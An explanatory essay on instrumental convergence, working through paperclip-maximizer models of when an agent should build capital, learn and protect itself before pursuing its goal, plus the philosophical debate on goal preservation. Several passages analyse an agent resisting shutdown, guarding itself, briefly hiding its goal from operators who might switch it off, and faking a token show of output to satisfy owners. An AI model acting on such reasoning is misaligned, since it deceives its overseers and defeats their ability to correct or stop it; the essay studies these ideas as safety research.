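# Why an agent with a long-term goal would seek wealth and knowledge first, and when that justifies delaying the goal

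## The paperclip maximizer and the terms of the question

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined agent whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips made as possible. Philosophers and AI safety researchers use it as a stock example of a very capable agent with an arbitrary aim. The encyclopedia entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, carry little apparent danger or emotional weight. Most writers use the example to illustrate a danger to people, but it also raises a narrower question about planning. The agent may end up with the most paperclips if it makes none for a long time while it protects itself, builds up wealth and learns. How long should it wait, and would an observer see it do much besides prepare?

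### Where the example comes from

An older thought experiment resembles the paperclip maximizer but gives the AI a mathematical goal. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum (a site where AI safety researchers post their work), describes an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. The entry traces the idea to Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, but only "possibly" and in slightly different wording.

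*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) introduced the paperclip example. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote this short paper about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He first uses paperclips to show that an artificial mind need not want anything a human would want, since it could care only about manufacturing them. Later, he describes a well-meaning team of programmers who make a mistake in the goal system, and the machine starts turning the Earth, then growing portions of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". The agent is therefore already building factories in one of the earliest versions of the story, though Bostrom doesn't say when it would make the paperclips.

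A few years later, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference, February 2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. His example was a chess robot, which would resist being switched off because it can't play chess when it is off.

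Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share many instrumental goals. Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its present name in *The Superintelligent Will* and paired it with an "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Orthogonality makes a brilliant paperclip maximizer conceivable, and instrumental convergence is supposed to allow some predictions about it.

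### A small factory

Suppose the agent owns one machine. In a year, the machine can either make a million paperclips or build two more machines like itself, which can start work at the beginning of the next year. Steel and power are free, and the machines never wear out.

Paperclips are the agent's final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake. Machines are an instrumental goal because the agent wants them only to make paperclips. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formally represents final goals as a ranking of final outcomes, and instrumental goals as choices between later situations in which the agent will still have choices to make. In the factory, the agent's options after one year are to own three machines or to own one machine and a million clips.

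A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Omohundro (2009) borrows the idea from economics to describe an agent's preferences in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk. For the simplest paperclip maximizer, the number is the count of clips made. When the agent is unsure what will happen, it weights each possible count by its probability, so an even chance of two million clips or none is worth the same as a certain million. The count does not depend on when the clips are made. A clip made in ten years adds as much as one made today, so delay alone does not lower the agent's utility.

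The horizon is how far ahead the agent counts results. With a horizon of one year, the agent should stamp clips at once, because new machines would arrive too late to matter. With two years, it should build first, because three machines stamping in the second year make three million clips, while one machine stamping throughout makes two million. With ten years, it should build for nine. Its stock of machines triples each year to reach 3⁹ = 19,683, which make about 19.7 billion clips in the tenth year. Switching to stamping a year earlier would yield 13.1 billion, and stamping from the start would yield ten million. The nine years of building are the investment phase, in which the agent builds capacity and produces little or nothing of its final goal. The start of the tenth year is the switching time, when producing becomes better than further investment.

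Some agents do value earlier results more than later ones. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a result loses value to the agent the later it comes. At 10% a year, a clip made a year from now counts for 0.91 of a clip today, and one made nine years from now for 0.42. In the two-year factory example, building first remains the better plan as long as the discount rate is below 100% a year; above that, the agent should stamp clips immediately. In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom allows that a very high discount rate would strongly discourage investment in technology. The hazard rate, the yearly risk that the agent is stopped or loses what it has built up, has a similar effect. A 50% chance of losing the factory between the first year and the second halves the expected value of everything planned for the second, as a 100% discount rate would.

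### Four claims that sound like one

Discussions of the paperclip maximizer often slide between four claims:

1. Wealth and knowledge are useful for most final goals (usefulness).
2. Most agents would pursue them (pursuit).
3. They would pursue them first, before turning to the final goal (priority).
4. They would do little else (dominance).

In the best-known statement of the thesis, Bostrom writes that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats these as separate claims, Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and denies that the first implies the second. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other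 people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The objection does not apply to the paperclip maximizer, which by stipulation values only paperclips. This makes the example easy to reason about but a doubtful guide to agents with several goals.

An agent that seeks wealth and knowledge also need not seek them before it starts on its goal. There is a good reason to start early on improvements. *Rational agents have universal drives*, a 2013 paper on Omohundro's website, observes that a system uses resources once to become more efficient and then benefits for the rest of its lifetime, so it benefits for longer if it makes the improvement sooner. But an agent can also gain wealth by making paperclips. Suppose it has to buy machines and can raise the money only by selling clips. A maximizer that counts clips made loses nothing by selling them, so it would make clips from the first day and spend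 the proceeds on new machines. It can also gain knowledge through production, since running a machine is one way to find out how to run it better.

Dominance is an even stronger condition than priority. In the two-year factory example, the agent builds first, as priority requires, but then spends half its time making clips. Investment would take up almost all of the agent's time only if the investment phase were long relative to the horizon.

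Thorstad adds a third and much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, on which agents would pursue such things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Dominance concerns the share of an agent's activity spent on these pursuits, which tells us little about their degree. An agent that spends 99% of its existence building up a workshop in a garage is a clear case of dominance. It is much less dangerous than an agent that seizes a country's steel industry in a week and makes paperclips for the following century.

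### Measuring dominance

Instrumental activity is dominant when it makes up most of what an agent does, by a stated measure. The measure must be stated because reasonable measures lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent. Suppose that in the ten-year factory, installing a machine takes a hundred decisions, while starting a machine on its year of stamping takes one.

| Measure | Building machines | Making paperclips |
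|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 years (90%) | 1 year (10%) |
| Resources, in machine-years | 9,841 (33%) | 19,683 (67%) |
| Decisions | 1,968,200 (99%) | 19,683 (1%) |
| Finished objects | 19,682 machines (0.0001%) | 19.7 billion clips (99.9999%) |

The factory makes no paperclips for the first nine of its ten years, yet two thirds of its machines' total working time goes into paperclips. The factory is tiny for most of that period and enormous at the end, so its machines do more work in the last year than in the previous nine combined.

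A longer horizon widens the gap. With a hundred years to plan for, the agent spends 99% of its time building machines, but paperclips still take two thirds of the machine-years. Slower growth lowers that share, but never below one half in this kind of model, because an agent that wants clips has no reason to build a machine unless it will run for at least as long as other machines had to work to build it. Each machine therefore spends at least as much time making clips as other machines spent building it, and the same holds for all the machines combined.

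Knowledge is an exception to this rule. Suppose the agent has one machine for all ten years and cannot build more, but nine years of tests would raise the machine's output a hundredfold. The agent should run the tests, because a single year at the higher rate yields a hundred million clips, against ten million from stamping throughout. Learning then takes 90% of the time and 90% of the machine-years. New machines add to the stock that later makes clips, whereas a better method gets more clips out of the same stock, so learning can take most of an agent's resources where building (in this simple model) cannot. Failed investments can also take most of an agent's resources. If a fire destroys the factory in the ninth year, before production starts, the agent will have spent all its time and resources on instrumental activity and will never make a paperclip.

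Instrumental activity also needs a definition. A machine that can only stamp paperclips is useful only for making paperclips, so an agent that wanted diamonds would not build one. Either agent could use money, electricity, general-purpose computers, security and information. If instrumental activity includes every means to the final goal, the factory's first nine years are wholly instrumental. If it includes only survival, general resources and information, those nine years do not count, and an observer could guess the final goal from the first machine. The claim that an agent's visible behaviour would consist mainly of survival, resource acquisition and information gathering uses the narrower definition, and it requires the further premise that the agent puts off specialized equipment as well as paperclips.

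### What different kinds of evidence could settle

Informal argument can establish that an agent has a reason to build or learn before it produces. It contains no quantities, so it cannot determine how long that reason lasts or when another reason outweighs it. Informal argument may therefore be enough to establish usefulness, but it is plainly not enough to establish dominance.

A worked model gives the switching time and every share in the table once the growth rate, horizon, discount rate and hazard rate are set, as in the factory example. The results are only as accurate as those inputs. The factory's tripling every year was assumed to keep the arithmetic easy, and slower growth or a real chance of fire would give a different answer.

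Theorems can show that, in specified kinds of situations, more of the possible utility functions favour one option than another, even when nobody knows an agent's final goals. Thorstad objects that a count over possible goals does not directly tell us how any given agent will behave, since that agent acts on the values it has. Tarsney is more sympathetic and finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful whatever one wants, but he also shows that many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. A preference at one choice also does not determine a timetable, so a proof that most agents would rather own three machines than one would not show how many years they would spend building.

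The closest thing to a direct test of priority and dominance is a controlled experiment, in which researchers give a system a known goal, vary the horizon or the risk of shutdown, and record what it does. The findings hold for the systems and tasks tested. Results from language models are harder to interpret because the training text may well include stories about paperclip maximizers, so a model that hoards resources might be imitating a familiar character.

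Records of AI agents on real systems are good evidence that a behaviour happens at all, because no experimenter staged it. But investigators usually have to infer the agents' goals. An agent that takes extra computing power may want it for a long plan or for its current task, or may have misread its instructions, and the log can look much the same in all three cases. An agent with an afternoon's work to do also has little reason for a long investment phase, so its log is much better evidence of whether it seeks resources than of what it would do with a century.

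## The argument from paperclips to wealth, knowledge and survival

Omohundro and Bostrom each listed instrumental goals they expected most advanced agents to share. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives Bostrom's five as self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) also mentions preventing "counterfeit utility", Omohundro's term for success that exists only in the agent's own records. For example, a paperclip maximizer would avoid tampering with its clip counter, because raising the count would not produce more paperclips.

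A list of useful things gives no reason to wait. For that, the argument needs a premise about time, and it then runs roughly like this:

1. Paperclips made later count for the agent, as those made now do.
2. Resources can yield more resources.
3. Knowledge makes resources more productive.
4. Only an agent that survives, and still has the same goal, will make the paperclips later.
5. Therefore the agent has a reason to protect itself and its goal, gather resources and learn before it makes paperclips.

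Premises 2, 3 and 4 are based on Bostrom's five entries. Premise 1 is on neither list, though the whole case for delay depends on it.

### Four premises and the goals that break them

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation supposes that an agent's final goal reaches some way into the future. A maximizer that counts every clip ever made has such a goal by definition, while an agent that wants as many clips as possible by six o'clock this evening barely does. The second agent might spend ten minutes oiling its machine, but it would gain nothing from building another machine that takes a year to finish. With a deadline that near, the other three premises can all be true without giving the agent a reason to put off its work.

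Omohundro argues that an agent would want resources because computing and building physically require space, time, matter and energy, and "almost any goal can be better accomplished" with more of them. That makes resources useful, but an agent has reason to delay its goal only if they also multiply. Bostrom's example of this is a self-reproducing space probe. An agent that could build one might settle a large part of the universe by building only the first probe, since the probes would build the rest.

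An agent doesn't need to keep gathering resources to meet a small fixed quota. If it wants ten paperclips and owns a machine that makes a million a year, it will finish in about five minutes. Bostrom objected in *Superintelligence* (2014) that such an agent might never stop working, because it can't be completely certain that it has met its quota and could keep spending resources to become a little more certain. He may be right about an agent that maximizes its probability of success, though an agent content with 99% would stop. But even the maximizer would make the clips first and recount and guard them afterwards, so it could spend nearly all its existence on instrumental activity without having delayed its goal.

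Bostrom gives two reasons for an agent to seek knowledge. An agent that reasons better makes better decisions, and better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants. A paperclip maximizer would value only knowledge that bears on paperclips. *You can't get more paperclips that way*, a page from Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment, argues that the agent would do best by taking human brains apart, archiving the information in them and simulating a much larger variety of minds. Keeping humans around for the good suggestions their varied experience could lead to would produce some paperclips, but fewer.

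Knowledge is of less use to an agent that values an activity for itself. Take an agent that wants to spend as many hours as possible bending wire by hand, whatever comes of it. An hour of bending is an hour of bending whether the agent is a novice or a master, so a better method gains it nothing and an hour in the library is an hour lost. (It might still study how to keep its joints from wearing out.)

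Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to survive because it can then act later to make its goal more likely. *The Veto Variable* makes a smaller claim that is harder to dispute, which is that if a goal takes any period of continued operation to achieve, it follows logically that an early shutdown means less of the goal is achieved. Some goals about how an agent acts require no such period. An agent whose only goal is never to deceive anyone loses nothing by being shut down, since it will deceive nobody while it is off.

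Premise 4 is slightly too strong, even for paperclips. Software can copy itself, as Bostrom points out, so losing one copy may matter little, and a successor with the same goal will do as well as the original. The plan requires that some agent with that goal survives and has the means to carry it out. A paperclip maximizer therefore might not always try to preserve itself, and might hand over its factory to a better maximizer.

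An agent that fits all four premises has a reason to seek wealth, knowledge and survival, but that reason may not justify delaying production. Arbital stresses that a maximizer doesn't settle for a plan that yields some paperclips when another yields more. Arbital uses this point to dismiss humane plans that people would like the agent to adopt, but it also applies to preparation. In the two-year factory example, spending the first year building always beats standing idle, but it loses to stamping clips if the discount rate is above 100%. The four premises show that preparation is better than doing nothing, but to justify delay it must also be better than making paperclips now, which depends on rates of growth.

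### Agents with more than one goal

The argument so far concerns only what would help an agent get paperclips. Thorstad calls this kind of claim Goal Realization. He separates it from the claims that agents would pursue such things (Goal Pursuit) and that they would do so to the point of disempowering humanity (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit). Thorstad quotes three recent definitions of instrumental convergence, from different groups of philosophers, and all three cover only what would be useful to an agent. Arguments about AI takeover depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, so they need much more support even if everyone accepts the definition.

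In his example, he would not rob a bank, but he still pursues money and remarks that he very much hopes to be paid every month. His other values limit the methods he will use and how far he will go, so we can't predict where an agent will stop just from knowing that money is useful to it. Many people draw a salary, few rob banks, and hardly anybody seeks permanent control over humanity, though all three would bring in resources.

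*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the same gap more formally. An agent may have several final goals, and survival can serve one of them without serving the set as a whole. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and also wants to obey its owner's order to switch off. Even if all four premises hold for the paperclip goal, the agent may still switch itself off, depending on how much weight it gives each goal. To predict what it will do, we need to know all its final goals and their weights.

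The obvious reply is that Thorstad's scruples protect the bank only because he has them and they are strong enough. An agent without scruples would rob it, and an agent with weak ones might do so if the stakes were high. A longer horizon raises the stakes. Suppose that an agent in the small factory considers a robbery as bad as losing ten million paperclips, however long its horizon. Suppose also that it would certainly get away with the crime, and that the money would buy one more machine at the start. Over one year, the extra machine would make a million clips, so the agent leaves the bank alone. Over three years, the machine and its descendants would add nine million, which is still too few. Over four years, they would add 27 million, so the agent robs the bank. Over ten years, they would add almost 20 billion.

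Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for a goal whose achievable value to the agent outweighs the harm of disempowering people, and he asks why anyone should expect developers to build agents with such goals. Compound growth is one possible answer, but it applies only to an agent that adds up all its goals on a single scale, with no limit to how much paperclips can contribute. An agent that refuses to rob banks for any number of paperclips would not rob one however long its horizon, and an agent that values the billionth paperclip much less than the first might not either. Still, Thorstad's objection is weakest for very patient agents with fast-growing resources, which are the agents most likely to delay their goals.

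Whether real systems will have strong enough scruples is an empirical question, and Thorstad is fairly optimistic. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research, a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and replied that its goal would be to eradicate suffering. The exchange shows that the model can recognize a monstrous plan when somebody describes it, but it is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do halfway through a long task, when the harmful step looks small and nobody asks about it.

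One failure Thorstad discusses bears directly on wealth. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to want the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He answers that this was a very simple system and that any current language model could explain the mistake. Even if such errors are rare, they matter for the question of delay, because an agent that wants resources for their own sake never switches to spending them, as a paperclip maximizer would at the switching time. Before then, an observer may be unable to tell the two agents apart, since both are gathering resources.

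A more radical objection is that agents need not have goals at all. *Against Instrumental Convergence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that a maximizer of almost any simple utility function would preserve itself and acquire resources, but holds that most possible minds are not utility maximizers in the usual sense. This doesn't affect the argument about the paperclip maximizer itself, but it is another reason to be cautious about generalizing from it. Thorstad mentions a similar doubt but sets it aside and argues on other grounds.

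### Whether the later agent will still want paperclips

An agent that delays making paperclips risks losing the desire to make them. If it builds for nine years before starting production, and its goal has a 10% chance of changing each year, there is only a 39% chance that it will still want paperclips when production is due to start. For the original goal, such a change has the same effect as a factory fire, so the hazard rate should include that risk.

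A change to an agent's goal can be worse than a fire. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters its utility function so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent stops collecting books and starts destroying them. If an agent's goal changed after it had spent years getting rich, it would have a fortune to spend on the new goal. That fortune would do more damage if it consisted of money and computers, which serve any goal, than if it consisted of machines that can only make paperclips. Omohundro and Bostrom both concluded that agents will usually protect their final goals from change.

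Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute that conclusion in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). They start from instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (*Instrumental Rationality*, 2013) defines as adopting suitable means to one's ends. They call this means-rationality and contrast it with ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to hold whatever the agent's ends are.

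They argue that an agent is means-irrational when it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. If it abandons a goal, any failure to achieve that goal comes later, when the agent no longer has the goal and so isn't required to take the means to it. The agent therefore never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time. Suppose the maximizer builds for nine years, gives up paperclips on the last night of the ninth, and sells its 19,683 machines for scrap. On this view, it has wasted a great deal of effort but made no mistake of instrumental rationality.

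*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* makes a limited claim, as Southan explained to critics on LessWrong. He agrees that keeping a goal normally makes the agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually rational. He denies only that instrumental rationality forbids giving it up, and he doesn't predict that AI systems will drop their goals. He also concedes that "timing problem" is not the best name. He reworked the argument after his supervisor pointed out that timing wasn't the real issue, but kept the old title because he feared a new one would complicate the journal's review.

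Most of the critics make some version of what the paper calls the delay objection. One of them adapts an example from the paper in which a woman called Marian wants to paint a wall blue, a job that takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose her wish to paint the wall and never finish. Southan and his co-authors would say that if she doesn't press it, she isn't irrational on the second day, because she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic agrees but places the mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and is rejecting a necessary means to it.

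The paper answers that an agent is normally irrational if it makes sure now that it will later lack the means to its goal, but not if the missing means is the goal itself, because by the time the agent fails, it no longer has the goal. The critic replies that this confuses failing to achieve a goal with failing to take the necessary means to it. People can fail to achieve a goal through bad luck without being irrational. An agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means, and Marian still has her goal when she fails to take them. The critic seems right, unless "having a goal" means something weaker than wanting it achieved.

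Other commenters put the objection in terms of utility functions. An agent can choose the plan with the highest expected total of V₀(sₜ), where V₀ is the values it has now and sₜ is the state of the world at a later time t. This agent judges the whole future by its present values. A paperclip maximizer of this type would refuse a painless change that made it want cakes, because the change would result in billions fewer clips. Alternatively, an agent can choose the plan with the highest expected total of Vₜ(sₜ), judging each moment by the values it will have then. One commenter observes that this second agent would want to rewrite itself at once to have a goal that is very easy to achieve. Another cites a paper by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter, who concluded that an agent resists changes to its goal if it evaluates the future by its current goal.

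Southan says he assumes neither type of agent. A commenter asks him about Ronya, who wants to eat cake whenever somebody offers it, gives up this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. The commenter counts this as one failure, which Ronya could have foreseen. Southan counts no failures: "She fails by 'the goal' but never fails by 'her goal.'" Seth Herd, another participant, thinks this reveals the real disagreement. Herd argues that an agent that doesn't care whether its goal is achieved doesn't have a goal in the ordinary sense, and that an agent that does care will decide against abandoning it. Southan uses a thinner definition, in which a goal is an end the agent intends to bring about, and he accepts that this is the place to challenge him.

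The critics have the stronger argument about the paperclip maximizer. Its utility is the number of clips made, whether or not it still wants clips in the tenth year, so it would count abandoning the goal as a plan that leads to fewer clips. The timing problem is a stronger objection to the general thesis, because the claim that rational agents keep their goals needs a further premise about how an agent values its future. Southan allows that such a premise may well hold for AI systems. One commenter argued that people are likely to build agents that judge the future by their present values, since humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful agents that aren't. Southan called this plausible, but pointed out that it makes the thesis depend on what people build, which Omohundro and Bostrom had hoped to avoid. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J.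 Dmitri Gallow gives the thesis some support from decision theory. He finds a bias towards preserving an agent's desires even when those desires are chosen at random.

A maximizer sometimes has no reason to keep its goal intact, because keeping a goal matters only if losing it would change later behaviour. One commenter imagines an agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and whose best plan is to obtain materials and then make clips. If killing could not increase output at the second step, the agent can drop its prohibition on killing during the first step and still do exactly the same thing. But an agent with a long plan can seldom be sure that a change is harmless, because a nine-year investment phase leaves plenty of time for unforeseen opportunities. Another commenter suggests that an agent may have a reason to change its goal, because it might expect its operators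 to turn it off if they find out that it is a paperclip maximizer. It may then get more paperclips by ceasing to want them for a while, provided that it can arrange to want them again.

### The charge that the thesis is incoherent

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues against the thesis as a whole. Arepo, who posts on LessWrong under that name, calls the essay a work in progress and claims no expertise in the field beyond two or three hundred hours of recent study and some earlier reading in philosophy. The essay makes three main arguments. First, instrumental convergence is one of a class of sweeping predictions people made before they had any evidence, and such predictions have rarely come true. Second, its definition has always been unclear, perhaps too unclear to predict anything, and Arepo suspects that nobody can fix it. Third, even on the most favourable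 reading, it predicts the behaviour of AI systems worse than a good general model should.

Bostrom's formulation is also vague, though that is a lesser fault than incoherence. He refers to a "wide range" of final goals without giving a way to count goals, and to raised chances of success without saying what they are compared with. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that reasoning of this kind requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and examines whether the existing accounts can support it. On a probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal by making it more likely than it would be under some alternative, so the result depends on which alternative is chosen. For the agent that discounts at more than 100% a year, building first promotes its goal compared with idleness but sets it back compared with stamping.

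Gallow makes "a wide range" precise by drawing the agent's desires at random, and can then prove which choices they favour, though Arepo could fairly answer that real developers don't draw desires at random. The argument is not vague for a single agent with a stated goal, horizon and set of options. The small factory, for example, has a best plan that anyone can check. Arepo's complaint applies to generalising from such an agent to intelligent agents in general.

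It applies most strongly to the version of the thesis that Arepo describes, in which an AI must optimise to achieve its goals reliably, and the best outcomes for an arbitrary agent are unlikely to leave humans in control. That version is close to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which Thorstad also finds unsupported but doesn't find incoherent. The poor record of similar predictions is a reason for lower confidence in all of them, but it doesn't show which of the four premises is false. Each premise is easy to test against a particular goal.

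Arepo also criticizes the use of the thesis to explain why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The criticism is sound, since we can't tell from the break-in alone what the agents wanted the access for. Explaining the attack by instrumental convergence requires evidence that the access was useful for many goals, and explaining it by delay also requires evidence that the agents were putting something off.

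## How long it pays to build wealth before producing

The small factory tripled every year, and its owner could change plans only at the start of a year. To see how much delay other growth rates justify, we can let the agent switch between investing and producing at any moment. It owns capital K, meaning machines, buildings, power and anything else that can make either paperclips or more capital. When the agent only invests, K grows by gK a year, where g is the growth rate. When it invests nothing, it makes pK paperclips a year, where p is the yearly output of one unit of capital. It has T years, nothing wears out, and every paperclip counts the same.

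### The switching rule

When s years remain, one unit of capital can spend a short time dt either making p·dt clips or building g·dt of new capital. If the agent then produces until the end, the new capital will make g·dt·p·s clips. This is more than p·dt whenever g·s is more than 1, so the agent should invest while more than 1/g years remain and produce after that. At 10% growth, it should build capital until the last ten years and then make clips. Because p cancels out of the comparison, the speed at which capital makes clips doesn't affect how long the agent should wait.

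The investment phase lasts T − 1/g years, a share of 1 − 1/(gT) of the horizon. By the switching time, capital has grown by a factor of e^(gT − 1), where e is about 2.718, and the agent ends up with e^(gT − 1)/(gT) times as many clips as it would get by producing from the start. With g at 10%, the results are:

| Horizon | Years of investment | Share of the time | Clips, compared with producing at once |
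|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years or less | 0 | 0% | the same |
| 20 years | 10 | 50% | 1.36 times |
| 50 years | 40 | 80% | 10.9 times |
| 100 years | 90 | 90% | 810 times |

If the agent starts with one machine that makes a million clips a year, it owns about 8,100 machines by year 90 and makes 81 billion clips in the last decade. Producing from the start would have yielded 100 million clips.

The share of time spent investing and the resulting gain both depend only on g multiplied by T. An agent with twenty years and 10% growth should therefore invest for half its time and gain 36%, as should an agent with a hundred years and 2% growth. At 3%, roughly the growth rate of the world economy in recent decades, an agent with a century should build for 67 years, which multiplies its clips by about 2.5. At 1%, an agent with a century should start making clips immediately.

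*Notes on Optimal Control Theory* (Calogero, 2020) solves this textbook problem for a factory that can either sell its output at a fixed price or reinvest it. With a growth rate of 1, the best plan is to reinvest everything until one unit of time remains and then sell everything. If the whole horizon is shorter than that, the factory never reinvests. Mathematicians call such a plan "bang-bang" because it always invests either everything or nothing. The problem allows a mix, such as 60% investment and 40% production, but the agent gains nothing from one. The choice between investing and producing is the same for every unit of effort, so whatever is best for one unit is best for all of them.

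Switching from building wealth to producing too late loses more than switching too early by the same number of years. Over a century at 10% growth, an agent that switches ten years too early still gets 74% of the best possible total. An agent that switches five years too late gets 82%, but at nine years late it gets 25%, and at ten years late it gets nothing. An agent unsure of its deadline therefore has a reason to err on the early side.

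The split is much more even in machine-years, as it was in the small factory. Building takes about 81,020 machine-years and making clips takes about 81,030.

### Risk and impatience

Suppose the hazard rate is a constant r. A clip planned for s years from now then counts for e^(−rs) of a clip today. An agent that also has a discount rate should add it to r.

New capital is now worth less, because the agent may not be around to use all of it. With this adjustment, the earlier comparison shows that the agent should spend the last −ln(1 − r/g)/r years producing, where ln is the natural logarithm. With g at 10%, that is 10.5 years instead of ten when r is 1%, 13.9 years when r is 5%, and 25.6 years when r is 9%. If r equals or exceeds g, the formula has no solution and the agent should never invest, however long its horizon.

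A moderate risk of disaster shortens the investment phase only a little. With a hazard of 5% a year and a century to plan for, the agent still builds for 86 years. Its chance of surviving those years is about 1 in 74, and if it doesn't survive, it never makes a paperclip. The plan is still right for an agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips, because it yields 37 times as many on average as producing at once.

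An observer of a thousand such agents would see about 987 spend their whole existence accumulating wealth. With a 5% discount rate instead, the timetable is the same, but every agent reaches year 86 and makes its paperclips.

Near the threshold, the best time to stop investing depends heavily on the exact hazard, but the choice has little effect on how many clips the agent can expect to make. At a hazard of 9.9%, the best plan is to invest for more than half of the century, yet this yields only about 4% more expected clips than producing at once. A small error in estimating the hazard would move the agent from fifty years of investing to none, and it would lose almost nothing either way. We should therefore not expect to predict how an agent will behave when the hazard is this close to the threshold.

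In the same model, cutting the hazard from 5% to 1% would raise the expected number of clips about 42-fold. If the agent could achieve that by keeping a fixed share of its capital on guard duty, where it neither builds more capital nor stamps clips, it should be willing to commit up to about 38% of its capital for the whole century. Self-protection can therefore be a large and permanent part of a long-horizon agent's activity, though how large depends on how much guarding reduces the hazard.

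A hazard may also depend on the agent's conduct. The owners of a paperclip machine might well lose patience with one that makes no paperclips. Suppose the agent faces a 2% hazard in any case and a further 5% in years when it produces nothing. The extra risk has the same effect on the decision as subtracting 5 percentage points from the growth rate, so the agent should start producing 25.5 years before the end instead of 11.2. If the extra risk is as high as the growth rate, it should never delay at all. (It might also get by with a small show of production, if the owners are easily satisfied.)

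### When growth runs into a ceiling

Exponential growth for a century is a generous assumption, and for a thousand years it is absurd. At 10%, capital would grow by a factor of about 10⁴³. So let there be a ceiling M on capital, and let growth slow as the agent approaches it, so that the growth rate is g·(1 − K/M) instead of g. The switch then comes when

g·(years left)·(1 − K/M) = 1.

An agent that starts with capital at a thousandth of its ceiling, with g at 10% and a century to go, should build for 74 years, until it reaches 62% of the ceiling, and make clips for the remaining 26 years. Growth slows near the ceiling, so building the last 38% would take too much time away from production. The agent makes about 160 times as many clips as it would by producing from the start. Without the ceiling, it could make 810 times as many.

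With the ceiling, a longer horizon reduces the share of time the agent should spend building, rather than increasing it. With a thousand years, the same agent should build for 114 of them, or 11% of the time. With ten thousand years, it should build for 138, or 1.4% of the time, and spend the rest making paperclips.

Growth that slows without stopping falls between these cases. An agent spreading through space at a constant speed reaches a volume that grows with the cube of time. If expansion takes all its effort, and its output afterwards is proportional to the volume it has reached, the best plan is to expand for three quarters of the horizon and produce for the last quarter, however long the horizon is. The best share of time to spend investing therefore depends heavily on the shape of growth. As the horizon lengthens, this share tends to 100% under exponential growth, stays at 75% under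 cubic growth, and falls towards zero when growth has a ceiling.

### When one year's clips lose value as they pile up

All these plans are bang-bang because the agent doesn't mind making 81 billion clips in one decade and none in the nine before. An agent has a reason to spread production out if it values each year's output separately and the millionth clip in a year adds less value than the first. Two standard ways to represent this are to value a year's output by its square root or, for a stronger effect, its logarithm. The table gives the share of its effort the agent should put into clips at various dates, with g at 10%, a horizon of a century and no hazard.

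| What the agent adds up | Start | Year 50 | Year 80 | Year 90 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Square root of each year's clips | 0.006% | 0.9% | 23% | 100% |
| Logarithm of each year's clips | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |

The logarithmic agent puts a share of 1/(g × years left) into production. It makes clips from the first day, so it has no investment phase in the strict sense, although building still takes most of its effort until year 80. Because it spreads production more evenly, it ends with about 16 billion clips, compared with the square-root agent's 61 billion. In every case the last ten years go entirely to production, since new capital no longer has time to make up for the clips forgone to build it.

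Economists usually assume such diminishing returns when they model a whole society's saving. In *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction*, Camacho, Ruan and Zou (2025) combine diminishing returns with a discount rate, a ceiling on capital and machines that wear out. Their planner has no final date and chooses at each moment how much output to consume and how much to invest. They find two thresholds of impatience.

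Suppose that each unit of capital yields 15% of its value in goods each year and loses 5% to wear, for a net return of 10%, and that the planner's utility is the square root of consumption. If the planner's discount rate is below 10%, the planner builds capital up to the ceiling in a finite time and stays there. At exactly 10%, capital and consumption stay constant. Between 10% and 12.5%, the planner invests, but too little to replace what wears out, so both shrink. From 12.5% upwards, the planner invests nothing and the capital wears away. The 10% threshold matches the rule for the paperclip factory, where waiting is worthwhile only if the growth rate exceeds the discount rate.

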